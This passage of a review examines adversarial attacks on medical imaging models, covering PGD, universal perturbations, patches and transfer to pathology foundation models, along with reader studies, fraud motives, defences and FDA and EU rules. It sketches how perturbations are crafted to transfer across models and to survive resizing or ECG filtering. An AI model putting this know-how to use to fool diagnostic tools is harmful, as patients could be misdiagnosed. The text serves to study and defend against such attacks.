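PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image first. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen.

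Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are visible and cover part of the image. They trained each patch to work in different positions, sizes and rotations. Patches computed on a second model reduced accuracy to 3.9% on retinal images, 9.7% on chest X-rays and 1.4% on skin images. On X-rays and skin images, these patches transferred better than the invisible PGD perturbations.

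A patch might cause errors simply by covering the disease or looking like another diagnosis. To check, Finlayson and colleagues pasted in patches made from the real images that the model had classified most confidently. Accuracy was then 78.5% on retinal images, 92.1% on X-rays and 67.5% on skin images, so the crafted patches did far more damage. The X-ray accuracy is misleading, though, because the ordinary patches cut the AUC for detecting pneumothorax from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. A model can guess and still be 92% accurate only if nearly all the images belong to one class.

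The newer work adds faint noise to the whole image and targets foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images. Developers build many diagnostic tools on each of these networks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed one noise pattern on the foundation model UNI2-h and tested it on that model and six others.

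Wang and colleagues' method needs no diagnoses. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier uses them to make the diagnosis. The method uses a form of PGD to make the altered images' features as different as possible from the originals'. It maximizes the average difference over many images so that a single pattern of changes would work on all of them. To improve transfer, the researchers randomly hid parts of the input and disabled some of the model's internal connections while computing the gradients.

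On a dataset with six types of tumour, which they had not used to create the pattern, accuracy fell by between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points, depending on the foundation model. They then tried the same pattern on two convolutional networks, KimiaNet and CSCO, although they had computed it on a transformer:

| Network and dataset | No attack | Same fixed pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet, LC25000 | 92.75% | 46.89% |
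| CSCO, LC25000 | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| KimiaNet, six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO, six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% |

The pattern had a budget of 20, almost certainly in grey levels. That is at least four times the budget Finlayson and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain with a smaller budget. Smooth muscle was less affected than other tissue, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its even texture.

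Tools that two hospitals buy from different companies could use the same foundation model. A pattern that corrupts the model's features would then affect both tools, even if each company had trained its own classifier and kept it secret. A company that tested only its final classifier would not learn how widely available the foundation model is to attackers.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

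Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images a little and raised it greatly under attack. These results come from the tissue slides, with AUCs under PGD at ε = 0.0015, and from the vision-language models, with accuracy under PGD at an unstated budget:

| Model and task | No attack: ordinary training | No attack: adversarial training | PGD: ordinary training | PGD: adversarial training |
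|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney cancer | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.429 | 0.932 |
| ViT, kidney cancer | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.827 | 0.906 |
| ResNet, stomach cancer | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, answers directly | 95.43% | 92.77% | 26.07% | 82.27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasons first | 94.25% | 91.47% | 25.14% | 84.45% |

Performance on unaltered images fell by at most 0.028 in AUC or 2.8 points of accuracy. This is near the low end of the 2 to 12 points that Mouton and colleagues measured on small medical images, although they used a much larger budget than the one for the tissue slides. Pramana and colleagues also needed 192 hours of training for each kind of image instead of 144.

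For stomach cancer, the ResNet's AUC under attack rose from 0.000 to 0.595, a large improvement but still close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. A clinic would not accept a tool that performed at that level on ordinary slides.

For kidney cancer, the adversarially trained ResNet did better under attack than either version of the ViT. For stomach cancer, the adversarially trained ViT did better than the ResNet, with an AUC of 0.657. Training method mattered at least as much as network design, which weakens the case for choosing a ViT for robustness alone.

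The protection may also be limited to attacks like those used in training. The pathology researchers trained their ResNet on PGD images at ε = 0.0015 and tested it with PGD up to the same budget. At ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded on 72.4% of tiles against this network and 64.0% against the ordinary one. A manufacturer that trained at such a small budget could not use the result to claim robustness at one grey level.

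In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, X-ray models trained with dual batch normalisation showed no significant loss of performance. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, however, the method added no robustness on kidney slides, and its AUC on unaltered slides was 0.946, slightly lower than with plain adversarial training.

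The method is also difficult to use in practice because it uses separate settings for unaltered and attacked images, and a hospital does not know which are which. The software has to use one setting for every image or guess which one applies. If a developer measures clean accuracy with the first setting and robust accuracy with the second, no single device in use would achieve both scores.

### Which results can be compared

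The closest comparison across research groups is between older white-box tests. All the results below are for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training under PGD, and all date from before 2025:

| Images | Study | ε in grey levels | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 | 2.5 or 5 | 91.0% | 0.00% |
| Retinal photographs | Ma and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 or 1 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
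| Chest X-rays | Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 | 2.5 or 5 | 94.9% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-rays | Ma and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 or 1 | 93.99% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-rays | Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | 95–98% | 0.8% |
| Skin images | Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 | 2.5 or 5 | 87.6% | 0.00% |
| Skin images | Ma and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 or 1 | 87.62% | 0.43% |
| Skin images | Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022 | 0.1 | 95–98% | 43.6% |

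Three groups found that a change of about one to a few grey levels made an undefended chest X-ray model fail almost completely. Their results are only roughly comparable, because the groups did not all use the same images, and Rodriguez and colleagues tried to make the model predict the least likely class, which is harder than causing any error.

The tissue-slide results do not belong in this table because they are AUCs, measured at budgets well below one grey level. An AUC of 0.429 means something quite different from an accuracy of 42.9%. Readers can still compare that study's ResNet and ViT at the same budget, though the doubts about ε = 0.1 apply.

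The vision-language scores cannot be compared with those from any other study until someone repeats the test with a stated pixel budget. Without one, it is unclear whether the attack behind the 84.45% score was stronger or weaker than the attack behind the chest X-ray model's 0%. The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is more reliable, provided that Pramana and colleagues attacked both versions in the same way.

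Transfer results depend on the model that the attacker starts from as well as on the target. BrainNet's 58.36% came from a closely related model at 7.7 grey levels, and KimiaNet's 46.89% came from an unrelated transformer at 20, so these numbers don't show which network is more robust. The success rates from Curl and colleagues and from Liu aren't comparable with either set of results, because Curl's came from untrained networks and Liu's include changes large enough to describe a different patient.

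## Would a clinician notice, and who could alter the input?

A clinician can only notice a change in an image they see. Diagnostic software often works on a copy of a scan, while the radiologist reads the original from the hospital's archive. If someone alters only the copy, the radiologist sees an untouched image, however visible the perturbation is, and the only sign of the attack is a model output that doesn't fit the image. If someone alters the stored image, the radiologist and the model both receive the altered version, so the radiologist might notice a visible perturbation.

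Researchers have often called a perturbation invisible because they could not see it themselves. Gabriel and Yusuf did so for chest X-rays at their smallest perturbation budget, as Finlayson's group had in 2018. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge the images, give better evidence.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether five breast-imaging specialists could recognise altered mammograms. The researchers altered the images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. One generator added cancerous-looking tissue to images without cancer, and another removed it from images with cancer.

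The group's diagnostic model first classified 363 cases correctly, but it misclassified the altered images in 251 of them. This was closer to tampering than to an adversarial attack, because the generators changed the visible evidence of disease.

Four of the specialists had 7 to 14 years' experience in breast imaging, and the fifth had less than a year. They labelled each image as real, fake or unsure, and made no diagnosis. They first judged 436 images, half of them fake, then studied 100 examples that each showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between them side by side. After this training they judged 440 new images, again half fake.

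| Reader and years of experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Real images recognised, before training | Fakes recognised, after training | Real images recognised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| Reader 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| Reader 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| Reader 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Reader 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

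Training had little overall effect. On average, readers recognised 49% of the fakes after training, up from 46%, but their recognition of real images fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues think better training could help, and Reader 3 did improve. Reader 2 caught more fakes mainly by calling more images fake, including half of the real ones. Taking longer didn't help either, since the two slowest readers were the least accurate.

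Readers who merely suspected fakes raised many false alarms. Before the main test, the researchers showed the five readers 100 real images without telling them what the set contained, and three of them accepted only 53% to 60% as real. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital, where altered images are presumably rare. Reader 4, the most accurate, recognised 71% of the fakes before training and called 6% of the real images fake. If 1 image in 1,000 were fake, only about 1 in 85 of the images this reader flagged would actually be fake.

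### Cardiologists and altered heart tracings

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues studied changes to ECGs that should not affect the diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. Their model sorted short ECG recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD made it misclassify recordings but left small square steps in the line that no heart would produce. The researchers therefore made PGD search for a perturbation that still worked after smoothing, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours. With this smoothed attack, the model misclassified 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly.

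Two clinicians, one a specialist in heart rhythms, compared 250 smoothed tracings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. In a second test, they tried to tell the altered tracing from the original in 100 pairs for each attack. They succeeded for 95% of the PGD tracings and 62% of the smoothed ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

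The first result is weaker than it looks, because a clinician who sees two nearly identical lines side by side can say that they belong to the same class without diagnosing either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, avoided this problem by asking three cardiologists to diagnose 12 original tracings and three altered versions of each, in random order. All three cardiologists gave every altered tracing the same diagnosis as its original. But with only 36 altered tracings, this result is still compatible with a true rate of changed diagnoses of up to about 8%.

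The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise, so a visible change may not arouse suspicion if it looks like a common fault. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists' diagnosis did not change because they judge rhythm by the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys.

### One clinician's reading of chest X-rays

Pal and colleagues altered chest X-rays by adjusting the text input that guides an image generator. A single clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images from a test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and for 73.8% of those from the multi-disease test. Pal and colleagues don't say how many images the clinician read, and they report no repeat readings of unaltered X-rays. Doctors sometimes read the same image differently on different days, so it is unclear how many of the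 changed interpretations were due to the attack.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* used a stronger design, although it tested blurring instead of attacks. Ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 mammography exams, with a different amount of blur for each radiologist. A similar study could measure how diagnoses change as the perturbation budget grows.

Pal and colleagues also claim that their generated images fool models better than PGD does and look more natural. The first part is doubtful because their PGD attack seems to have worked badly. It did less damage than FGSM, normally the weaker attack, in three of six comparisons. On one network, PGD lowered the AUC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson's group had reduced the AUC of a chest X-ray model to 0. Pal and colleagues don't report ε or the number of steps.

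The clinician assessed only the generated images, so that assessment does not support the second part. Pal and colleagues describe visible patterns in their PGD images, but a smaller perturbation budget might have removed them.

### Why a small ε can still be visible

A norm measures the size of a change, but people respond more to its pattern. If an attacker adds 1 to every point of an ECG, the whole line moves up and keeps its shape. Adding 0.1 and −0.1 to alternate points makes the line jagged. The shift is ten times larger in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, but a cardiologist would be more likely to notice the jagged line.

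Chen and colleagues replaced the norm with a measure of smoothness:

d(δ) = var(δ_i − δ_(i−1))

The smoothness measure is the variance of the differences between neighbouring points of the perturbation δ. It is 0 for the upward shift and 0.04 for the jagged line. Fifty-seven people without medical training judged which of two altered tracings looked closer to the original. In 81% of the trials, most raters chose the tracing made with the smoothness measure over the one made with the L2 norm.

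Both attacks by Han and colleagues apparently allowed each point to move by up to 10 units, but clinicians recognised the PGD tracings far more often than the smoothed ones.

How visible a change to an image is also depends on its surroundings. A pattern that disappears in the texture of a colour photograph can stand out against the smooth greys of a scan. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) report in *When Background Matters* that attacks developed on photographs leave conspicuous distortions in greyscale medical images. Their attack changes only patches of background outside the area of diagnostic interest, by at most 16 grey levels. This leaves the visible signs of disease intact, but a radiologist may still notice noise in a plain background, especially after zooming in or narrowing the display window.

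### What similarity scores leave out

Curl and colleagues point out that the attack success rate does not show how a perturbation affects an image's appearance. Many researchers therefore add a similarity score. One of the most common is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small matching windows:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

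Here μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness in each window, σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances, and σ_xy is the covariance, which shows whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the software averages the scores over the whole image.

That average can hide small, important changes. If erasing a tumour that covers 1% of a scan lowers SSIM to 0 there and leaves it at 1 everywhere else, the image still scores about 0.99. Pal and colleagues' generated X-rays averaged 0.91, the highest of the four attacks they compared, but their clinician's interpretation changed for 26.2% of the multi-disease images.

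The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) has a similar weakness because it depends only on the average squared change. Changing every pixel of an 8-bit image by one grey level gives an average squared change of 1 and a PSNR of 48 decibels. Erasing a lesion that covers 1% of the image and is 10 levels brighter than its surroundings gives the same values. A radiologist would probably not notice the faint noise, but erasing the lesion could lead to a missed diagnosis.

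Other scores use neural networks. LPIPS compares two images by a network's internal values. FID compares whole sets of images, so it cannot show whether any single scan has kept its diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues measured similarity with Med-CLIP, a medical image-text model, and the score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 as they raised the budget from 4 to 16 grey levels. But they had designed the attack to change the internal values of related models, so the drop could reflect changes in Med-CLIP's internal values as much as changes a person would see.

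### When the image and the answer disagree

If someone alters only the model's copy of a mammogram, the radiologist may see a normal image and a report of cancer. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert could easily catch such an attack because the model's answer doesn't match the image. They did not test this claim, which depends on the expert trusting their own reading.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly, or even when it contradicts one's own judgement. None of these reader studies measured it. Zhou and colleagues' specialists made no diagnoses, and the cardiologists judged the tracings without an AI answer. A direct test would give clinicians unaltered images with a correct AI answer, a wrong one or none, and compare their diagnoses. It would need no adversarial examples, because the clinician never sees one in this situation.

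Even a clinician who overrules the model may not suspect an attack. Zhou and colleagues' model, at its standard threshold, missed 30 of 74 unaltered images with cancer and raised a false alarm on 45 of 364 without it. A radiologist who used this model would see errors regularly, so one caused by an attack would look like an ordinary mistake. Overruling the model might protect the patient, but the attack could continue unnoticed.

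Whether a clinician catches the error also depends on how the hospital uses the model. A radiologist who reads every scan in full can find a pneumothorax that the model missed. If the model decides which scans to read first, an attack can delay that reading by hours. A family doctor who uses a model because they cannot interpret retinal photographs has no opinion of their own to check its answer against.

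Tampering is even harder to notice in borderline cases. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note in their 2019 *Science* article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that no single doctor can say for certain whether some moles are benign. An attacker could alter only images like these, and a reviewer would have no clear correct answer to check the classifier's output against.

### Who would gain from an attack?

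The *Science* article focuses on people who send data to someone else's algorithm and profit from the answer. American doctors and hospitals send billions of claims a year to insurers, which increasingly use machine learning to check them. Some providers already bill for more expensive services than they delivered, a practice called upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud is a $250 billion industry.

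They describe how this could lead to attacks on images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if its software classifies a photograph as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that each photograph came from the right patient, the clinic would have a reason to add an adversarial perturbation to the genuine photograph. Chen and colleagues make the same point about ECGs, which are distinctive enough to identify a person, so a swapped tracing could fail an identity check that a slightly altered one would pass.

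A company testing a drug or device in a trial might also have a motive to alter the images taken after treatment, if regulators accepted an algorithm's measurements as evidence that the treatment worked. Some motives might be well meant. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who words a patient's record to get past an algorithm that would wrongly refuse a painkiller.

The evidence for these motives comes from billing. It shows that people manipulate data when payment depends on it, but not that they would choose PGD. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson expects doctors to be more comfortable with rotating or rescaling a picture than with sending an obviously fraudulent one. He also considers attacks meant to hurt patients unlikely, noting that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it.

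His most useful question for a manufacturer is whether the people who supply the data and the people who run the algorithm want different answers. A hospital that uses a model on its own patients usually has no reason to deceive it, but an insurer has more cause for concern when it receives images from clinics it pays.

### Access to the image and the model

An attacker needs to be able to change the input, and needs either the model or a substitute on which to compute the change. The dishonest clinic takes the photograph itself, so it can easily alter the image, but it probably doesn't have the insurer's model and would have to rely on a transfer attack. In tests, transfer attacks have ranged from almost harmless to devastating. Keeping the training data secret may not prevent them. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning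 Models*, cite work in which Minagi's group computed perturbations for medical models without using any medical images for training.

An outsider, by contrast, would first have to reach the image. According to *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), a Medical Xpress news report, Han's group acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to repeat their attack on data from a real device such as a smartphone. Chen and colleagues also ran a computer simulation of interference with an ECG during recording, but they lacked the equipment to try it on a patient simulator. An intruder who can change a hospital's stored scans could also delete them or swap two patients' images, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

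### Do compression and resizing remove the perturbation?

An image may pass through several processing steps before it reaches the model. Rounding to whole grey levels can erase the smallest perturbations, but relying on other steps for protection is risky. Pal and colleagues tested JPEG compression on a multi-disease model whose AUC was 0.799 without an attack and 0.496 under PGD. Compression raised the AUC under attack only to 0.533, which recovers about an eighth of the loss. Slightly blurring the images instead raised it to 0.512. They do not state how strongly they compressed the images, and their PGD patterns were large enough to see. Compression might remove more of a perturbation as small as one grey level.

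They did not test resizing, but its possible effect can be estimated. Zhou and colleagues reduced some mammograms from 4096 by 3328 pixels to 1728 by 1408, so each new pixel combined about 5.6 old ones. If neighbouring pixels move up or down by one grey level at random, averaging shrinks the typical change to about 0.4 of a level, but it preserves the full change if all the pixels in a group move in the same direction. An attacker who knows how the software resizes images can include that step in the gradient calculation and find a pattern that survives resizing.

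Chen and colleagues similarly designed ECG perturbations to survive the noise filters that devices commonly use, then filtered the altered ECGs. For each pair of original and target classes, the attacks still succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on average. Processing that can stop other attacks may therefore do little against those designed to survive it.

### Checks that do not depend on eyesight

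Software may detect perturbations that people miss. Joel and colleagues trained neural networks to tell attacked cancer scans from clean ones. In tests with PGD at ε = 0.004, or about one grey level if they scaled pixels from 0 to 1, the best detector correctly classified 100% of CT scans and mammograms and 90% of MRI scans. Detection was less reliable at smaller values of ε. None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier, which was also true of the detector tests by Ma and colleagues.

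Finlayson and colleagues propose a check that needs no knowledge of the attack. When the scanner or camera takes an image, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and stores it securely. Investigators can later compare it with the hash of the data that reached the model. This would expose a painted tumour as well as an invisible perturbation. It would not stop a doctor choosing a favourable camera angle, because the comparison detects only changes made after capture. Compression and resizing also change the hash, so the software would have to make the comparison before those steps.

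### Recorded attacks

In March 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. In 2026 Pal and colleagues still described the malicious use of altered X-rays as a theoretical possibility. Neither paper describes a systematic search for incidents, and a successful attack might leave little evidence. If someone altered only the model's copy of a scan and the hospital then deleted that copy, investigators would have an unaltered scan and a wrong answer, as they would after an ordinary error. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to keep the exact input the model received, or at least its hash, with every result.

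## What do regulators and standards require?

The United States and the European Union both require manufacturers of diagnostic AI to protect it against cyberattacks, and regulators in both have named evasion attacks as a risk. But none of the main laws, guidance documents or standards sets a minimum robust accuracy for diagnostic models or a perturbation budget for testing them. The American text on evasion is still a draft, and the European one will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

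### The American draft on AI devices

In the United States, most diagnostic software needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers of AI devices should file. Its cybersecurity section covers "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to make a model misclassify them.

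The FDA's draft guidance dates from January 2025. For the 2026 fiscal year, the agency put the final version on its B-list, for documents it publishes if resources permit. The final version became a top priority on 1 October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), and the agency aims to finish it within 12 months. It could miss that target, since one item on the new priority list is left over from last year. Even the final guidance would not be binding, because "should" in these documents means recommended, not required.

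The FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests suit the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. A fuzz test sends the software malformed inputs, such as a truncated image file, and checks how it responds. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the product. Neither has to include a search for adversarial examples. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find them, because an X-ray with a one-level perturbation is still a valid file and random changes rarely alter an image in the way needed to fool a model. Penetration testers could run PGD, but the draft names no attack method, perturbation budget or pass mark. A manufacturer that lists evasion as a risk might still struggle to explain why fuzz testing is enough.

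The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns as defenses against evasion. Such checks would catch a corrupted file but probably not a faint perturbation. The FDA wants manufacturers that use adversarial training to explain how they manage the possible loss of accuracy, so they would need results on both unaltered and attacked images. The FDA's draft suggests cryptographic hashes for data poisoning but not for evasion, although Finlayson and colleagues proposed using them to check the images that reach a model.

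Where the risk justifies it, the draft also calls for evidence that the model copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes" in its inputs. A manufacturer could meet this by testing on images from several scanners, which would reveal little about how the model handles changes crafted to fool it.

### What American law already requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has been binding since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. In the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency counts even a USB port as an ability to connect, so most diagnostic software probably qualifies. The manufacturer must file three things:

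- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity
- a list of the device's software components

It must also supply patches, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

It is unclear whether a weakness to adversarial examples counts as a vulnerability of this kind. Almost every undefended model has it, and no patch removes it completely. The case for counting it as one would be stronger if someone published a universal perturbation that worked on one company's device, because anyone able to alter the images could use it. The company might then have to retrain the model.

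The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that manufacturers of AI devices can agree on some changes with the agency in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such a plan includes performance requirements, and changes that follow it need no new submission if the device remains safe and effective. Retraining can change which images an attack causes the classifier to mislabel, so a plan that allows retraining should include repeating the attack test.

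The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance dates from 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the revision as a Level 2 update, the category for minor or technical changes. The guidance is final but not binding. Its recommended tests include fuzz testing and "robustness", which here means how software handles malformed and unexpected inputs, but not a search for adversarial examples.

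The FDA's advice on reporting is more useful for attack tests. It recommends stating who did the testing and how independent they were of the developers. The report may also give each testing tool's name, version and settings, which for PGD would include the step size, number of steps and number of restarts. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the original report. The manufacturer should also explain why it left any problem unfixed.

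The FDA also treats security flaws more strictly than ordinary software defects. A company may leave a defect alone if it rarely matters in normal use, but a flaw that an attacker can exploit may need fixing because the attacker can trigger it on purpose. The agency wants manufacturers to show how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients at once. The universal pattern that Wang and colleagues found for pathology models would be such an attack.

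Manufacturers must also follow the FDA's quality system rule, which since 2 February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality management. The rule requires them to verify and validate the finished design, so a company that specifies a robust sensitivity of at least 90% at ε = 1/255 is legally required to verify it. But the rule does not require a company to specify robustness to PGD.

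The FDA may not see the records either, because it generally does not check compliance with the quality rule when it reviews 510(k) submissions. Many devices reach the market by this route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

### The European AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly names adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults. The required cybersecurity measures include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples.

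Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. It does require the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so an official test could follow.

The cybersecurity paragraph first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This phrase might not cover the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues feared, because a dishonest clinic that alters its own photograph before sending it to an insurer may be an authorised user. The sentence about adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

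A medical AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires a notified body to assess it. Notified bodies are organisations that national authorities designate to certify products. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs this assessment. The manufacturer prepares one technical file for both laws, and the assessment under the MDR also covers the AI Act's requirements. The file must include the cybersecurity measures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports.

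These duties were due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

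In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of the MDR that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annexes. If lawmakers adopt it, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would have to introduce the article's requirements through medical device law.

Until then, the MDR alone applies. Since May 2021, it has required manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security, verification and validation into account. It does not mention adversarial examples, but a notified body could ask about them. Researchers have documented this weakness in medical models since 2018, so it is arguably part of the state of the art.

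### Voluntary standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which are meant to prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs. The user still has to choose that range and decide what result is good enough.

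ISO 14971 (2019), the main standard on risk management for medical devices, is less specific about AI but has more influence on what manufacturers do. The FDA refers manufacturers to it, along with AAMI CR34971, a guide to applying it to machine learning. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and each manufacturer sets its own limits for acceptable risk. A company can estimate how often a scanner produces a blurred image, but it has no recorded evasion attacks from which to estimate how often someone will run PGD.

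NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, describes PGD and other evasion attacks and gives manufacturers and regulators a common vocabulary. It is a reference document with no pass/fail criteria.

A more specific European text may eventually come from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which have been drafting a standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. If the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the AI Act requirements it covers. A main reason for the postponement was that the standards for high-risk AI were not ready when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Using such a standard would be voluntary, but if it specified an attack and a budget, many manufacturers would probably adopt them to simplify their assessment.

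| Text | Status | Binding? | Attack, budget or pass mark | What the manufacturer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft, January 2025 | No | None; describes model evasion | Explanation of how tests fit the model's risks |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, February 2026 | No | None | Security test reports and risk documents |
| Section 524B | In force since March 2023 | Yes, for cyber devices | None | Vulnerability plan, security evidence, component list |
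| FDA quality system rule | Current version in force since February 2026 | Yes | None | Usually nothing for a 510(k); keeps records |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Due to apply to devices from August 2028 | Yes, from then | None; names adversarial examples | Technical file with signed test reports |
| MDR | In application since May 2021 | Yes | None | Technical file with verification and validation |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 from 2021, Part 2 from 2023 | No | Assessment methods, but no budget or pass mark | Nothing, unless it relies on the standard |
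| ISO 14971 | Current edition from 2019 | Not by itself | None | Risk management file |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published in 2025 | No | Describes attacks, but no budget or pass mark | Nothing |

### What the public can see

The FDA publishes summaries of most of its marketing decisions, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these summaries report an adversarial test. Finlayson's group, Ma's group and others attacked research models, so their results can't provide that count.

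A manufacturer may have run an adversarial test even if its 510(k) summary doesn't include one. The FDA requires the summary to explain the basis for finding the device equivalent to an older one. If neither device has an adversarial test, the comparison may not include one. Manufacturers put cybersecurity evidence in a separate part of the submission and leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary. They can also file a 510(k) statement instead of a summary.

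In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends including more information about AI devices in public summaries, and gives an example summary with a model card, a short description of a model and its performance. A manufacturer could easily add the model's robust sensitivity to such a card, along with the attack settings used to measure it.

European summaries are unlikely to reveal more, because the MDR requires them only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. The AI Act could help hospitals, though, because it will require the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested and that users can expect.

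### Should regulators set a minimum score?

A regulator could require, for example, a robust sensitivity of at least 90% under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. The main argument for such a rule is that manufacturers currently choose their own tests, and the choice can decide the result, as it did when Croce and Hein ran different attacks on the same network at the same ε. A common test would make it harder to pick an attack that makes a classifier look robust. It would also help companies that give up some accuracy for robustness compete with those that skip the work and advertise a better score on ordinary images.

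A single numerical threshold would mean different things for different devices. The same ε allows different changes in 8-bit and 12-bit images, and the standard version of AutoAttack does not fit many diagnostic models. A sensitivity of 90% might be adequate for software that gives a radiologist a second opinion, but not for software that decides on its own which patients to refer.

Regulators could deal with these differences by setting a separate test for each type of device. The FDA can already attach requirements, called special controls, to a new device type when it authorises the first device of that type. A special control for chest X-ray software could specify the finding, pixel scale, attack and minimum score.

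The harder objection is that such a rule could harm patients. Undefended chest X-ray models fail almost completely at about this budget, so the rule would effectively make adversarial training, or some other strong defence, compulsory. Suppose an ordinary model detects 95% of diseased patients without an attack and none under attack, while an adversarially trained one detects 93% and 70%. If q is the share of diseased patients whose images someone attacks, the trained model detects more of them when

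0.93(1 − q) + 0.70q > 0.95(1 − q)

This is true only if q is above 2.8%, or about 1 patient in 36. Below that, the rule would cause more missed diagnoses than it prevented.

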